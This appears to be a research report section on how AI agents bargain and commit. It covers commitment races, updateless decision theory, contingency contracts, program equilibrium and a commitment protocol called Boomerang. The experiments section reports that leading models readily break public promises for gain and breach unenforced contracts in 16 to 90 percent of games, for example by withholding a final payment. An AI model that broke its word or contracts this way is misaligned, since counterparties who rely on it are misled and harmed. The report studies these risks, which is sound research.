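The arguments so far mostly treat a commitment as a single demand made at one moment. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes a longer process. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, each choose a program, a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if bargaining fails. A program can respond to the other agent's program. For example, Alice's might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would accept, and otherwise insist on at least half.

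The model splits Alice and Bob's interaction at a time T, when both agents first know which program each has committed to. T depends on when they choose their programs and how long they take to verify them. After T, the programs determine the outcome. If the demands are compatible, Alice and Bob divide the resource. If not, each follows its plan for disagreement, which could be to walk away or fight.

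Before T, an agent can make a partial commitment, which rules out some programs without choosing one. Alice might promise never to accept less than half, or hand her remaining decisions to a successor she has trained to bargain in a certain way. This lets her bind herself early on some points while she keeps thinking about the rest. She can also use the time to develop better ways of making and checking commitments.

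Agents can open or close the channels through which they learn about each other's commitments. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet prove to Bob that she will. Bob might commit to a high demand first, hoping she will adjust to it. If she shows him that she has closed her channel and so cannot learn of his demand, he has less reason to make it. But Bob can close his channel for the same reason, and they may then commit to incompatible programs. A mandatory delay before commitments become binding could give them time to notice the incompatibility.

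The model does not assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, because that would require accurate expectations about each other, which Alice and Bob may have little basis for before T. In the game of Chicken described at the start of this report, going straight is the better choice for a driver who thinks the other is more than two thirds likely to swerve. If both drivers put that chance at 80 percent, both go straight and crash.

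To keep the model simple, the post assumes that all commitments are fully credible, that neither agent has private information, and that only two agents interact. The last assumption excludes reputation, so the model cannot show whether reputation would prevent a race. The post also does not calculate how often bargaining would fail.

### Experiments with AI agents

The case for commitment races is still theoretical, and Kokotajlo described his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held". The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* classifies its work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), a proposed way to make the resulting conflicts less damaging, as conceptual and not empirical. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a plan for testing whether AI models make commitments that would rule out these improvements.

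Existing experiments mostly test whether commitment helps AI agents cooperate. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu and Ganapathi Subramanian (2025) let learning agents bind themselves to plans they had proposed, and these agents earned more than those trained with other methods. In *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave commitment devices to agents based on language models. The devices helped in simple games, but the agents used them less well in complex ones. These results show that AI agents can benefit from commitment, but in a race the problem is that agents commit too early.

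*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent language models consistently defect in one-off games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, whether or not they reason at length first. Greater capability evidently does not guarantee cooperation. But defecting is always the better choice in that game, so the finding is weak evidence about whether the same models would recognise a commitment race, where holding back may be in their own interest.

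*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models readily break public promises when they can gain from it. The experimenters wrote the promises, and breaking them carried no penalty. The models' behaviour therefore suggests that an AI system's word alone would not make a threat credible, and that a race between such systems would require a stronger way to bind them. None of these experiments let agents decide how much to learn about each other before committing.

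## Commitments made in ignorance of a possibility

Suppose the directors who set a $16,000 limit on the price of a house later learn of the bank's veto, which none of them had imagined. They would like to raise the limit, but if they raise it whenever they hear something new, sellers will stop taking their limits seriously. Philosophers have debated a general form of this problem, asking whether a rational agent should keep to a plan that was worth adopting but no longer seems best.

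### The toxin puzzle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a puzzle that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire offers to pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You keep the money whether or not you drink. You may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for backing out.

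Most people would gladly drink the toxin for a million dollars. But you already know tonight that by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will bring you only pain. If nobody can intend to do what they expect to have no good reason to do, you cannot form the intention, and you don't get the money.

The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen think that a rational person can win the million dollars. They hold that being rational means deliberating in the way that serves you best overall, which may differ from choosing the best action at each moment. Someone who sticks to worthwhile plans gets the money and a day of pain, while someone who always chooses the best action gets neither. Since the plan to drink was worth adopting, they conclude that drinking is rational too.

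Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, objects that the reason for forming the intention to drink the toxin is not a reason for drinking it, since the million dollars is earned by the intention alone. Gauthier's comparison shows that it is beneficial to become someone who will drink. This does not show that drinking is rational, because it may sometimes be beneficial to make yourself do something irrational.

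Even if Gauthier is right about the toxin, his view does little to justify keeping mistaken commitments. The underlying principle, as Levy states it, is that a rational intention justifies the later act only if circumstances turn out as the agent expected. They do in Kavka's story. But the principle would not justify drinking the toxin if you discovered that it was deadly, and it doesn't justify the directors keeping their limit once they know about the bank.

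### When to reconsider

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Michael Bratman defends keeping to plans on the grounds that people have little time to think and need to coordinate with others. If you intend to fly home on Sunday, you can book a taxi and your spouse can plan to meet you, but these arrangements are of little use if you keep reconsidering when to fly. Bratman concludes that people should normally not reconsider their intentions, though they should not treat them as irrevocable.

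The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, which gives you no reason to act once your view of the situation turns out to be wrong. Bratman replies that this overlooks the time and effort it takes to think again. Suppose you are on your way to the theatre when you hear about a concert you had not considered. The concert would be worth 3 more to you than the play, but you would lose 5 in time and trouble by changing your plans. It is then reasonable to see the play, even though you would choose the concert if you were deciding from scratch. If the concert were worth 10 more, you should reconsider.

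People rarely make this calculation, because it takes time too. They rely on habits that determine which surprises make them stop and think. Bratman judges these habits by their long-term effects. If a habit works well enough in general, someone who follows it without reflection acts reasonably, even when reconsidering would have been worthwhile.

A standard objection to theories of this kind is that they amount to "rule-worship", meaning that they tell you to follow a rule even when you can see that breaking it would be better. Bratman tries to avoid this by limiting his account to people who don't stop to deliberate about whether to reconsider. This limit makes the account more plausible, but it leaves little protection for a commitment that its maker already sees as a mistake. It is also hard to know how well a habit will work in the kinds of situations nobody has yet imagined.

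### Uncertainty and unawareness

An agent who is uncertain has several possibilities in mind and does not know which is true, whereas an agent who is unaware of a possibility has never thought of it. Pettigrew illustrates the difference in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* with an example in which you try to guess the politics of your friend Jan. You assign a probability of 3/12 to her being a liberal, 2/12 to her being a centrist, and 7/12 to her being a conservative. These probabilities are your prior, which means you hold them before receiving new evidence.

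If you learn that Jan is not a conservative, the standard rule is to drop that possibility and scale up the others in proportion, to 3/5 and 2/5. But suppose you learn nothing about Jan, and it occurs to you for the first time that she could be a leftist, which is a case of awareness growth. The standard rule does not help here, because your original probabilities already add up to 1 and leave nothing for the new possibility.

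An agent can prepare for surprises by reserving some probability for "something I haven't thought of". This may make the agent more cautious about committing, but doesn't settle what it should do once it thinks of the specific possibility.

The problem is most serious for an updateless agent, which keeps to the policy that looked best according to its prior. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (updateless decision theory) (Demski, 2024) starts with a well-known example. Omega, a being that can predict what you would do, flips a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying gains you nothing. But before the flip, being someone who would pay had an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays.

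Anyone who can predict such an agent knows that it will carry out its policy, even without a contract or a missing steering wheel to bind it. This gives the agent an advantage in a commitment race, but its prior may leave out an important possibility.

### Alice and the predictor

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) examine this problem in *Open-minded updatelessness* because they worry that early AI systems might rush into disastrous commitments. In their version of Chicken, a predictor either dares (goes straight) or swerves, and Alice sees this move before she chooses. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves after the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash.

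A normal predictor foresees Alice's policy perfectly and responds in its own interest. It swerves if she would dare no matter what, and dares if she would swerve when dared. A "crazy" predictor always dares. It need not be irrational, since it might have bound itself to a standard of fairness that Alice has never heard of.

Let p be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy. If Alice always dares, she gets 0 against a normal predictor and −10 against a crazy one, for an average of −10p. If she swerves when dared, both types dare and she always gets −1. Swerving is therefore better if −1 is greater than −10p, or p is above 1/10.

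Suppose Alice has thought of both types and p is 0.05. Her best policy is always to dare, which has an average payoff of −0.5. If the predictor then dares, she knows it is crazy, because a normal one would have swerved. An updateless Alice still dares, and they crash. Swerving would save her this time, but if she were an agent who swerves in this situation, normal predictors would dare against her too.

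Now suppose Alice has never conceived of a crazy predictor. She expects every predictor to swerve if her policy is to always dare, so she adopts that policy and expects a payoff of 0. But the predictor dares. In the model, this makes her think of the crazy type for the first time, although a real agent might instead doubt what she saw. Macé and colleagues define three ways she could respond.

A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan. This can be disastrous, and it is sometimes impossible, for example if the agent discovers a rule that forbids the action it had planned.

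An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start, had it been aware of everything it is aware of now. In the ex ante optimal version, it then follows the policy that looks best from that prior, among those consistent with its past actions. The predictor's move makes Alice aware of the crazy type, but she does not treat the move as evidence that this predictor is crazy. If she decides that p should have been 0.05, she still dares.

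The unexploitable version does the same unless changing its policy would let an opponent exploit it, in which case it keeps to a policy that was acceptable before its awareness grew. The table shows the results if Alice decides p should have been 0.5.

| | When dared, Alice | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed-minded** | dares | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| **Open-minded, ex ante optimal** | swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 |
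| **Open-minded, unexploitable** | dares | 0 | −10 | −5 |

### Why Alice cannot have both

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an opponent does best by making the agent aware of more possibilities, and the agent's new policy then does worse against that opponent than its old one would have. They prove that an agent cannot always be both ex ante optimal and unexploitable, and Alice's case is enough to show this.

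Suppose p is above 1/10. Once Alice has seen the predictor dare and thought of the crazy type, she can either dare or swerve. If her policy is to dare, she averages −10p, which is less than −1, so the policy is not ex ante optimal. If her policy is to swerve, a normal predictor foresees this and dares, because daring makes her think of the crazy type and swerve. She gets −1 against that predictor, whereas her old policy would have given her 0, so she is exploitable. If p is below 1/10, daring is both ex ante optimal and unexploitable.

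Something similar could happen to the directors. If they raise their limit when they learn that some banks can block sales at low prices, a seller whose bank has no such right can profit by mentioning this.

Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante optimal version because Alice endorses her revised prior, and swerving is the better policy under that prior. At p = 0.5, swerving lowers her payoff by 1 against the normal predictor but raises it by 9 against the crazy one, an average gain of 4. If she insisted on being unexploitable, she would give up this gain to deny one type of opponent a small win. If Alice had known about both types from the start, she would have chosen to swerve when dared, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of that too, so open-mindedness leaves her no worse off than full awareness would have.

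The argument against this version is that it weakens the commitment against normal predictors, which would have swerved for a closed-minded Alice. If nearly all predictors are normal, an Alice who overestimates p loses 1 almost every time in exchange for protection she rarely needs.

Macé and colleagues acknowledge that an open-minded agent might sometimes want to make itself closed-minded. It might do so to save on computation, or because it fears that further thought will lead it to beliefs or preferences it now rejects. Opponents might also find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make the policy a more effective commitment. An agent that closed its mind would face the original problem again, with a somewhat better prior.

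### Choosing a prior after the fact

Alice's decision depends on whether p should have been above 1/10, which she has to work out after the possibility has occurred to her. A popular proposal called reverse Bayesianism says that becoming aware of a new possibility should not change the relative probabilities of the ones an agent already had in mind. If you decide that Jan is a leftist with probability 1/4, you scale down the other three probabilities to 3/16, 2/16 and 7/16, so Jan is still three and a half times as likely to be a conservative as a centrist.

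This rule doesn't directly determine how much probability the new possibility should get. It sets no limit on p for Alice, who had considered only the normal predictor.

Pettigrew also argues that the rule is wrong, beginning with a counterexample from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You are staying with your friend Bob, a tenant, and hear someone singing in the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, so "Bob" and "a tenant" each have a probability of 1/2. Then you realise there might be another tenant. If the two probabilities have to stay equal, the probability that the other tenant is singing must be zero, which is absurd.

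A version of the rule that compares only separate, maximally specific possibilities avoids this problem, but Pettigrew has a counterexample to that too. Suppose you think Jan is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then discover that there are two kinds of liberal. With nothing else to go on, you might reasonably give each of the four positions a probability of 1/4. You now think Jan is twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative, when before you thought the two equally likely. You could justify this change on the grounds that you would have set your prior this way if you had known about all four positions from the start, which is the same test an open-minded Alice applies.

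But dividing probability equally makes the answer depend on how Alice describes the possibilities. With one normal type and one crazy type, p is 1/2 and she should swerve. If she distinguishes ten kinds of normal predictor, p falls to 1/11 and she should dare. Macé and colleagues use equal division only as an unrealistic illustration. They suggest Alice could instead consider which evolutionary processes might have shaped her opponents.

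Pettigrew doubts that any general rule will settle such cases. He takes six arguments for the standard way of responding to evidence and applies them to awareness growth, where they no longer support the same conclusion. Some allow any new probabilities, others set modest limits, and others set limits that he finds implausibly strict. Some philosophers hold that a given body of evidence always justifies exactly one set of probabilities. They would have an answer for Alice, but those who reject this view can expect two reasonable agents in her position to choose differently.

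Adding possibilities along the way can also harm an agent's ability to learn. Macé and colleagues took the term "open-minded" from a theory by Wenmackers and Romeijn, in which a learner can add new hypotheses. Sterkenburg and de Heide show in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that this theory loses the usual guarantee that the learner's predictions will come to match those of the true hypothesis. They propose a modified theory that keeps a version of the guarantee.

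### Opponents who choose what Alice thinks of

If Alice revises her prior whenever she thinks of something new, the commitment race that Kokotajlo described could start again. An opponent could bind itself to an outlandish strategy and let her learn about it. She might then conclude that she should have planned all along to give in. Every agent would have a reason to be the first to adopt a strategy that nobody else had imagined.

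Open-mindedness limits this kind of manipulation but does not prevent it. If Alice had already thought of the strategy, seeing it in use would not change her prior. If she hadn't, her new prior should reflect how likely the strategy was at the start, not the fact that someone has just used it. In practice, though, she may give too much weight to whatever has just surprised her. An opponent can also reveal possibilities that make her give in and hide those that would make her stand firm.

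She would also have to separate what she has learned by observation from what she has worked out by thinking. She can imagine not having seen the predictor dare. It is much less clear what probability she should have given a mathematical statement before she proved it, and there is no accepted method for deciding this.

### Learning without losing influence

Being updateless does not remove the trade-off between learning and influencing others. An agent that never updates is hard to coerce, but it is stuck with any false beliefs it had when it fixed its prior.

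If an agent learns everything first and then decides which facts to act on, others can influence that decision through the facts, unless the decision doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, in which case it might as well not have learned them. Some defenders of updatelessness reply that information can never hurt an updateless agent, because it can respond to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. This is reassuring only if the earlier self had a good idea of what might happen, which it would not have after thinking about bargaining for only three seconds.

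Open-mindedness is a compromise in which new possibilities can change an agent's policy but ordinary evidence cannot. Demski argues that evidence eventually has to count too. Suppose Omega flips a coin once, it lands tails, and Omega comes back every week to ask for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 each week instead. An updateless agent pays every week forever. Demski expects that by the hundredth week, many people would feel foolish for paying so much for the sake of something that never happened. A reader commented on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that this is no different from agreeing once to a recurring payment, and Demski conceded that the example mainly persuades those who already share his intuition.

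He puts more weight on a second example, in which an agent's prior gave a 50 percent chance of ending up in a world run by lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to act on the latest evidence. The agent turns out to live on Earth. If the lizards' reward is large enough, an updateless agent still refuses to pay Omega, because the lizards would have rewarded that policy, even though it now knows they do not exist. Agents need a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, but such a prior probably includes many strange possibilities like this one.

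Demski suggests a remedy, which he does not fully endorse, in which an agent acts on a prior that lags behind its evidence but eventually takes in every fact. The agent could still pay Omega after a recent coin flip, but would stop paying for an old one.

One reader objected that strange possibilities trouble ordinary agents too, since someone might avoid apples for life in case a god rewards this after death. Demski agreed but thinks updateless agents have a worse problem, because an ordinary agent on Earth can at least stop caring about the lizards once it knows where it is. Another reader suggested that rewards for a policy in some worlds might cancel out punishments for it in others. Demski admitted that he had overstated the danger but doubts that everything would cancel.

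Another objection is that an agent that updates will sometimes wish it had bound itself not to, and might rewrite itself to be updateless. Demski replied in 2024 that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved that updateless agents would keep their own decision theory either. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of updateless decision theory. These results weaken his reply wherever their conditions hold.

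### Bargaining between possibilities

Demski has explored another compromise, in which an agent treats the possibilities in its prior as parties to a negotiation. Suppose someone with $500 knows that Omega will use the same coin flip for five requests. They maximise the product of their final wealth after heads and after tails, as in the Nash bargaining solution, rather than their average wealth.

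| Payments to Omega | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| **1** | 10,500 | 400 | 4,200,000 |
| **2** | 20,500 | 300 | 6,150,000 |
| **3** | 30,500 | 200 | 6,100,000 |
| **4** | 40,500 | 100 | 4,050,000 |
| **5** | 50,500 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy is to pay twice and then stop. Maximising average wealth would mean paying all five times and being left with nothing after tails.

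Demski (2025), in *Geometric UDT*, turns this idea into a general rule. The baseline is what an agent that updates normally would do. Among the policies that improve on this baseline under every hypothesis, the rule selects the one with the largest product of gains. In his example, a machine does not know whether people value rainbows or puppies, and each is equally likely. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies.

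Suppose outcomes count under a hypothesis only in the world where that hypothesis is true. An updateless machine then finds out what people value and makes that, which is worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth only 50. If outcomes also count in the world where the hypothesis is false, always making rainbows is worth 0.5 × 200 = 100 on average, more than the 95 from making what people value. The updateless machine then ignores the evidence and makes rainbows even if people want puppies. Demski's rule prevents this by requiring the machine's policy to do at least as well under the puppy hypothesis as normal updating would. He believes the same method can handle uncertainty about which prior is correct.

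The rule fails if two hypotheses are exact opposites, because any gain for one is then a loss for the other. The product of gains is always zero, so the rule cannot rank the improvements available to everyone else. A reader also objected that if people care equally about both worlds, making only rainbows is the right choice, because rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that people truly value only one of the two, and that if it is puppies, a machine that makes only rainbows is an avoidable catastrophe.

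## Commitments with conditions

A conditional commitment depends on a later event or on what another party has committed to. The directors who capped the price of a house could have made their limit depend on an event by tying it to an index of house prices. They could also have made it depend on the seller's commitment by telling their agent to insist on $16,000 unless the seller was already bound to a higher price. Conditions on events help when circumstances change. Conditions on commitments can prevent clashes and support cooperation, but opponents can sometimes exploit them.

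### Conditions on events

Suppose a baker wants a farmer to supply berries next summer. The berries will be worth $60 to the baker. They will cost the farmer $20 to supply if there is no spring frost, and $120 if there is, because he will have to buy them elsewhere. The two cases are equally likely. If the farmer has to deliver either way, his average cost is $70, so he won't accept any price the baker is willing to pay.

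They can still make a deal if the farmer has to deliver for $40 only in a year without frost. Each then gains $20 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $10. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa discussed such agreements, called contingency contracts, in 1982. Sandholm and Lesser note that these contracts can allow deals that no unconditional contract would, but also describe three problems with them.

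The parties can only write conditions for events they know could matter. The baker and the farmer can write a clause about frost, but not about a plant disease that neither has heard of. When a program negotiates for someone, that person also has to enter everything they know about possible events into the program, which is slow and error-prone.

Another problem is that the number of cases grows quickly. If the value of the berries depends on 10 yes-or-no events in combination, the contract has to cover 1,024 cases, and with 20 events, more than a million. The relevant events can include other contracts that one of the parties might sign in the meantime.

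Finally, sometimes only one party can observe an event. Suppose the contract excuses the farmer if his own crop fails, rather than if a weather station records frost. If another buyer offers $55, he can falsely claim that the crop failed and sell it to that buyer instead. The parties need an affordable method of verification that neither can manipulate. A public index often provides one, though an index can also fail. Sandholm and Lesser's solution lets either party leave for a fixed fee, so the contract needs no list of events.

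### How AI models use contingency clauses

AI models can write long contracts cheaply, which might make detailed conditions more practical. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026), Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated catering contracts with each other. Each contract lasted 11 weeks, and in most settings the caterer faced changing ingredient prices, spoilage and incomplete deliveries. The models could have agreed, for example, that the customer would pay less after a short delivery, or that the caterer would make up the shortfall later.

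The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but none of their contracts included a contingency clause. In four of the six settings, every pairing of models reached contracts that left both sides better off on average than no deal. In the two most uncertain settings, only 3 of the 9 pairings did so in one and 7 in the other. Contracts with well-chosen contingencies could have given both sides more without being harder to keep. When the researchers told the models to include contingency clauses, the models did, but the clauses they chose made the contracts little more complete or reliable.

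Contingency clauses also don't make a contract binding. In a separate test, nobody enforced the contracts, and each model dealt with a partner who kept to the terms unless the model broke them first. The models broke them in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, often withheld the customer's final payment once all the food had arrived. Breaches were about as common when the contracts were easier to keep or had more contingency clauses. The breach rate fell to between 3 and 13 percent when the researchers told the models not to break contracts or gave them reasons to protect a continuing relationship.

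The form of a condition can matter too. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of AI models crossed a board by paying coloured chips to enter squares of the same colour. Each player had plenty of chips in one colour but lacked another, so they often needed each other's help. They could sign a contract under which one player would pay when the other reached a particular square. A program made these payments automatically for some contracts, while for others a separate AI model reread the players' negotiation each turn and decided whether the contract covered the move.

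| Boards where each player needed the other | Both players finished |
|---|---|
| **No contract** | 61% |
| **Contract carried out by a program** | 79% |
| **Contract in ordinary language** | 46% |

Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few for both players to finish. But players with contracts in ordinary language made fewer additional trades. When they turned down a trade, they cited the contract 94 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for players whose contracts were carried out by a program. They seem to have treated an incomplete contract as if it were complete. The experiment used older models, such as GPT-4.1, playing against copies of themselves. Wyse and colleagues warn that precise contracts may do less well when the parties cannot foresee every outcome.

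### Cooperating on condition

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a binding, unconditional promise to cooperate gives the other player no reason to cooperate. If A is bound to cooperate, B gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. But suppose each player can adopt the rule "I cooperate if you are committed to this same rule; otherwise I defect". If both adopt it, each gets 3. A player who switches to anything else makes the other defect, and then gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even if they play only once.

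The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalized this idea in 2004. In his model, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and chooses an action. A program can follow the rule above by checking whether the two programs are identical. The programs are in a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows that in two-player games, a suitable set of conditional commitments lets the players reach any feasible and individually rational payoffs in equilibrium. Payoffs are feasible if the players can reach them through some combination of actions, or a lottery over such combinations. They are individually rational if each player gets at least as much as they could guarantee themselves whatever the other did. The commitments are voluntary, because each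 player can still choose to play the original game without one.

Conditional commitments make better outcomes possible, but the players still have to agree on one. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting, so the theorem covers both the outcome in which each player gets 3 and the one in which each gets 1. It also covers a lottery in which both cooperate one third of the time, and A cooperates while B defects the rest of the time. A then averages 1 and B averages about 4.3. If B will cooperate only on these terms and A insists on equal treatment, neither player's condition holds and both defect.

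To hold such a lottery, the players need a method that neither can rig. For example, each can secretly choose 0 or 1, with one result if the numbers match and another if they differ. If either player chooses at random, both results are equally likely whatever the other does. In Tennenholtz's model, each program randomises separately, which can be wasteful. Suppose two people want a prize worth 10, and neither gets it if both claim it. A joint lottery gives each 5 on average, but if each independently claims the prize half the time, each averages only 2.5.

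Conditional commitments can also contradict each other or leave the outcome undecided. In a 2007 draft of the paper, Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each offer a product for $500 but promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players commit to doing whatever the other does, they could both cooperate or both defect. If one commits to matching the other and the other commits to doing the opposite, no outcome satisfies both commitments. Kalai and colleagues avoid these problems by allowing only commitments that together always determine an outcome.

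A promise to match a competitor's price, rather than undercut it, is consistent, but it can help shops keep prices high. A shop has little reason to cut its price if its competitors will immediately match the cut, so the sellers cooperate at their customers' expense.

### Seeing and understanding a commitment

These results hold only if each party's commitment responds to the other's actual commitment, not just to an announcement of it. In Tennenholtz's model, each program can read all of the other, and nobody can replace a program afterwards. Kalai and colleagues likewise assume that each player's commitment can depend on the other's actual commitment, and that both players know the payoffs. Several works question such assumptions. *Conditional Recall* (2025), for example, points out that an agent may be unable to inspect all of another's code, or that the other agent may change its code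 after the inspection.

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* drops the assumption that the players know everything relevant about each other. Its agents can also commit to reveal private information if certain conditions are met. The paper proves that, under suitable assumptions, they can then reach outcomes that are efficient even given all the information.

Conditioning a commitment on another program's code can be hard even when the code is fully visible. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect against one that differs by a single space. Running the other program to predict its choice is more flexible, but if both programs try this, neither finishes. One solution is for each program to cooperate immediately with a small probability and otherwise run the other and copy its choice. When two such programs interact, one of the nested simulations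 eventually cooperates without running another program, and every program above it copies that choice.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, prove that some programs that look as if they would defect against each other cooperate, and that others do the reverse. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) also reports that analysing an opponent's code proved so unreliable in a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament that the top finishers ignored it.

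AI models can often work out what such programs do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to read 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84 percent when they scrambled all the names in the code. Later models may well do better, but an agent that relies on another's commitment may also face code written to mislead it.

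Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other and revise each program after seeing the opponent's previous version. The programs analysed each other's code most in the first round and much less after that. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the model increasingly wrote simple programs that responded to the opponent's past moves. Much of the cooperation therefore probably came from ordinary reciprocity, which players who meet only once cannot use.

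### Demands that give way

Conditional commitments might also seem to prevent the kind of clash that occurred when the company and the house seller sent their letters. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource, without yet knowing that the other has done the same. Each could instead commit to demanding 60 percent unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment.

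However, an opponent who knows about this exception can exploit it. Suppose A and B are dividing 100. A commits to demanding 60, but will accept whatever is left if B has committed to an incompatible demand. If B is already bound to demand 60, the exception lets A avoid an impasse and get 40. But if B learns of A's rule before committing, B can demand 90 and leave A with 10. Without the exception, B would have settled for 40 and A would have received 60.

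| | B was already bound to demand 60 | B learns A's rule before committing |
|---|---|---|
| **A never withdraws** | 0 | 60 |
| **A withdraws if the demands clash** | 40 | 10 |

Let r be the probability that B is already bound. A gets 60(1 − r) on average if it never withdraws, and 40r + 10(1 − r) if it is willing to withdraw. Never withdrawing is better if r is below 5/9, about 56 percent. If both sides think a clash is less likely than this, each has good reason to stay unconditional, and they may both end up with nothing.

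A could limit the damage by withdrawing only as far as an equal split. An opponent who foresaw this could get at most 50, so A would lose 10 instead of 50. But if B were bound to demand 60 whatever happened, A would still get nothing. Two agents who both withdrew to a fair split would avoid an impasse only if their ideas of fairness were compatible. Renegotiation programs instead leave the demands unchanged and make a clash less harmful.

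If A gave way only to opponents who committed before they could know about the exception, agents would again benefit from committing in ignorance. A would also need a reliable record of when each opponent committed.

### The Boomerang protocol

A proposal called Boomerang provides such a record and gives agents time to withdraw. It relies on a shared system for making commitments, such as the Ethereum network or a powerful international body. The name refers to the game of Chicken, in which a driver can commit to going straight by throwing away the steering wheel. In Boomerang, the wheel comes back once, so the driver has one chance to catch it before the commitment becomes permanent.

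The protocol has three basic rules:

1. Every commitment is tentative for a fixed period after its publication. Nobody can shorten this period, since agents would then race to end it early.
2. Before the period ends, each agent submits a final decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, in the form of a hash. A hash is a code computed from a message in such a way that nobody can work backwards to the message. The agent adds random characters first, so that others cannot find the message by trying likely ones. Once the period has ended, the agent reveals the decision, and anyone can check that it matches the hash.
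3. An agent can make its decision depend on another agent's only if its own tentative period ends later.

Agents also must not reveal their decisions early, because that could turn a decision into a threat. To prevent this, the protocol lets anyone who learns a decision too early cancel the commitment.

The proposal illustrates these rules with a version of Chicken in which swerving ruins the car's paint. Each cell gives Alice's payoff first.

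| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | −20, −20 | −20, 10 |
| **Alice dares** | 10, −20 | −100, −100 |

The drivers will collide in three minutes, and commitments are tentative for one minute.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| **0:01** | Alice publishes a commitment to dare. |
| **0:02** | Bob has not yet seen it and publishes the same commitment. |
| **0:53** | Bob submits a hashed decision to withdraw if Alice does not. |
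| **0:55** | Alice submits a hashed decision not to withdraw. |
| **1:01 and 1:02** | Alice's tentative period ends, followed by Bob's. |
| **1:04 and 1:07** | Bob reveals his decision, then Alice reveals hers. |

Alice's commitment becomes binding and Bob's does not, so Bob swerves. Alice gets 10 and Bob gets −20. Without the protocol, both would have got −100.

Bob's conditional decision is his best choice whatever Alice does. If she keeps her commitment, he loses 20 instead of 100. If she withdraws and swerves, he can still dare and get 10. He cannot pressure her into withdrawing by refusing to withdraw himself, because she has to decide without seeing his decision and cannot make hers depend on it. She can expect him to give way, so she keeps her commitment.

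Alice and Bob might later notice a better outcome, in which they both stop and Bob publicly admits that Alice is the braver driver and pays her 1. Alice would get 11 and Bob −1. But Alice will not withdraw unless she can rely on Bob to keep his side of the deal, and the third rule prevents her from making her decision depend on his later decision.

A fourth rule solves this by letting Bob give her that right. At 0:37, he publishes a tentative commitment to the new deal and lets Alice's earlier decision depend on it. She decides to withdraw if he confirms the deal, he confirms it at 1:39, and they both stop. But Alice can reject Bob's offer, hoping for a better one. If she does this too close to the deadline, he may not have time to make another, so the protocol may also need time limits on offers and rejections.

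### Weaknesses of the protocol

The protocol does not remove the advantage of committing first. Alice wins because she published one second before Bob, and agents who expect later committers to give way have a reason to publish an ambitious demand quickly. The proposal is meant to limit the race to the beginning, after which speed should no longer matter. The protocol also helps only with mistakes that agents notice during the tentative period. Directors who learned of a bank's veto a month later would still be bound.

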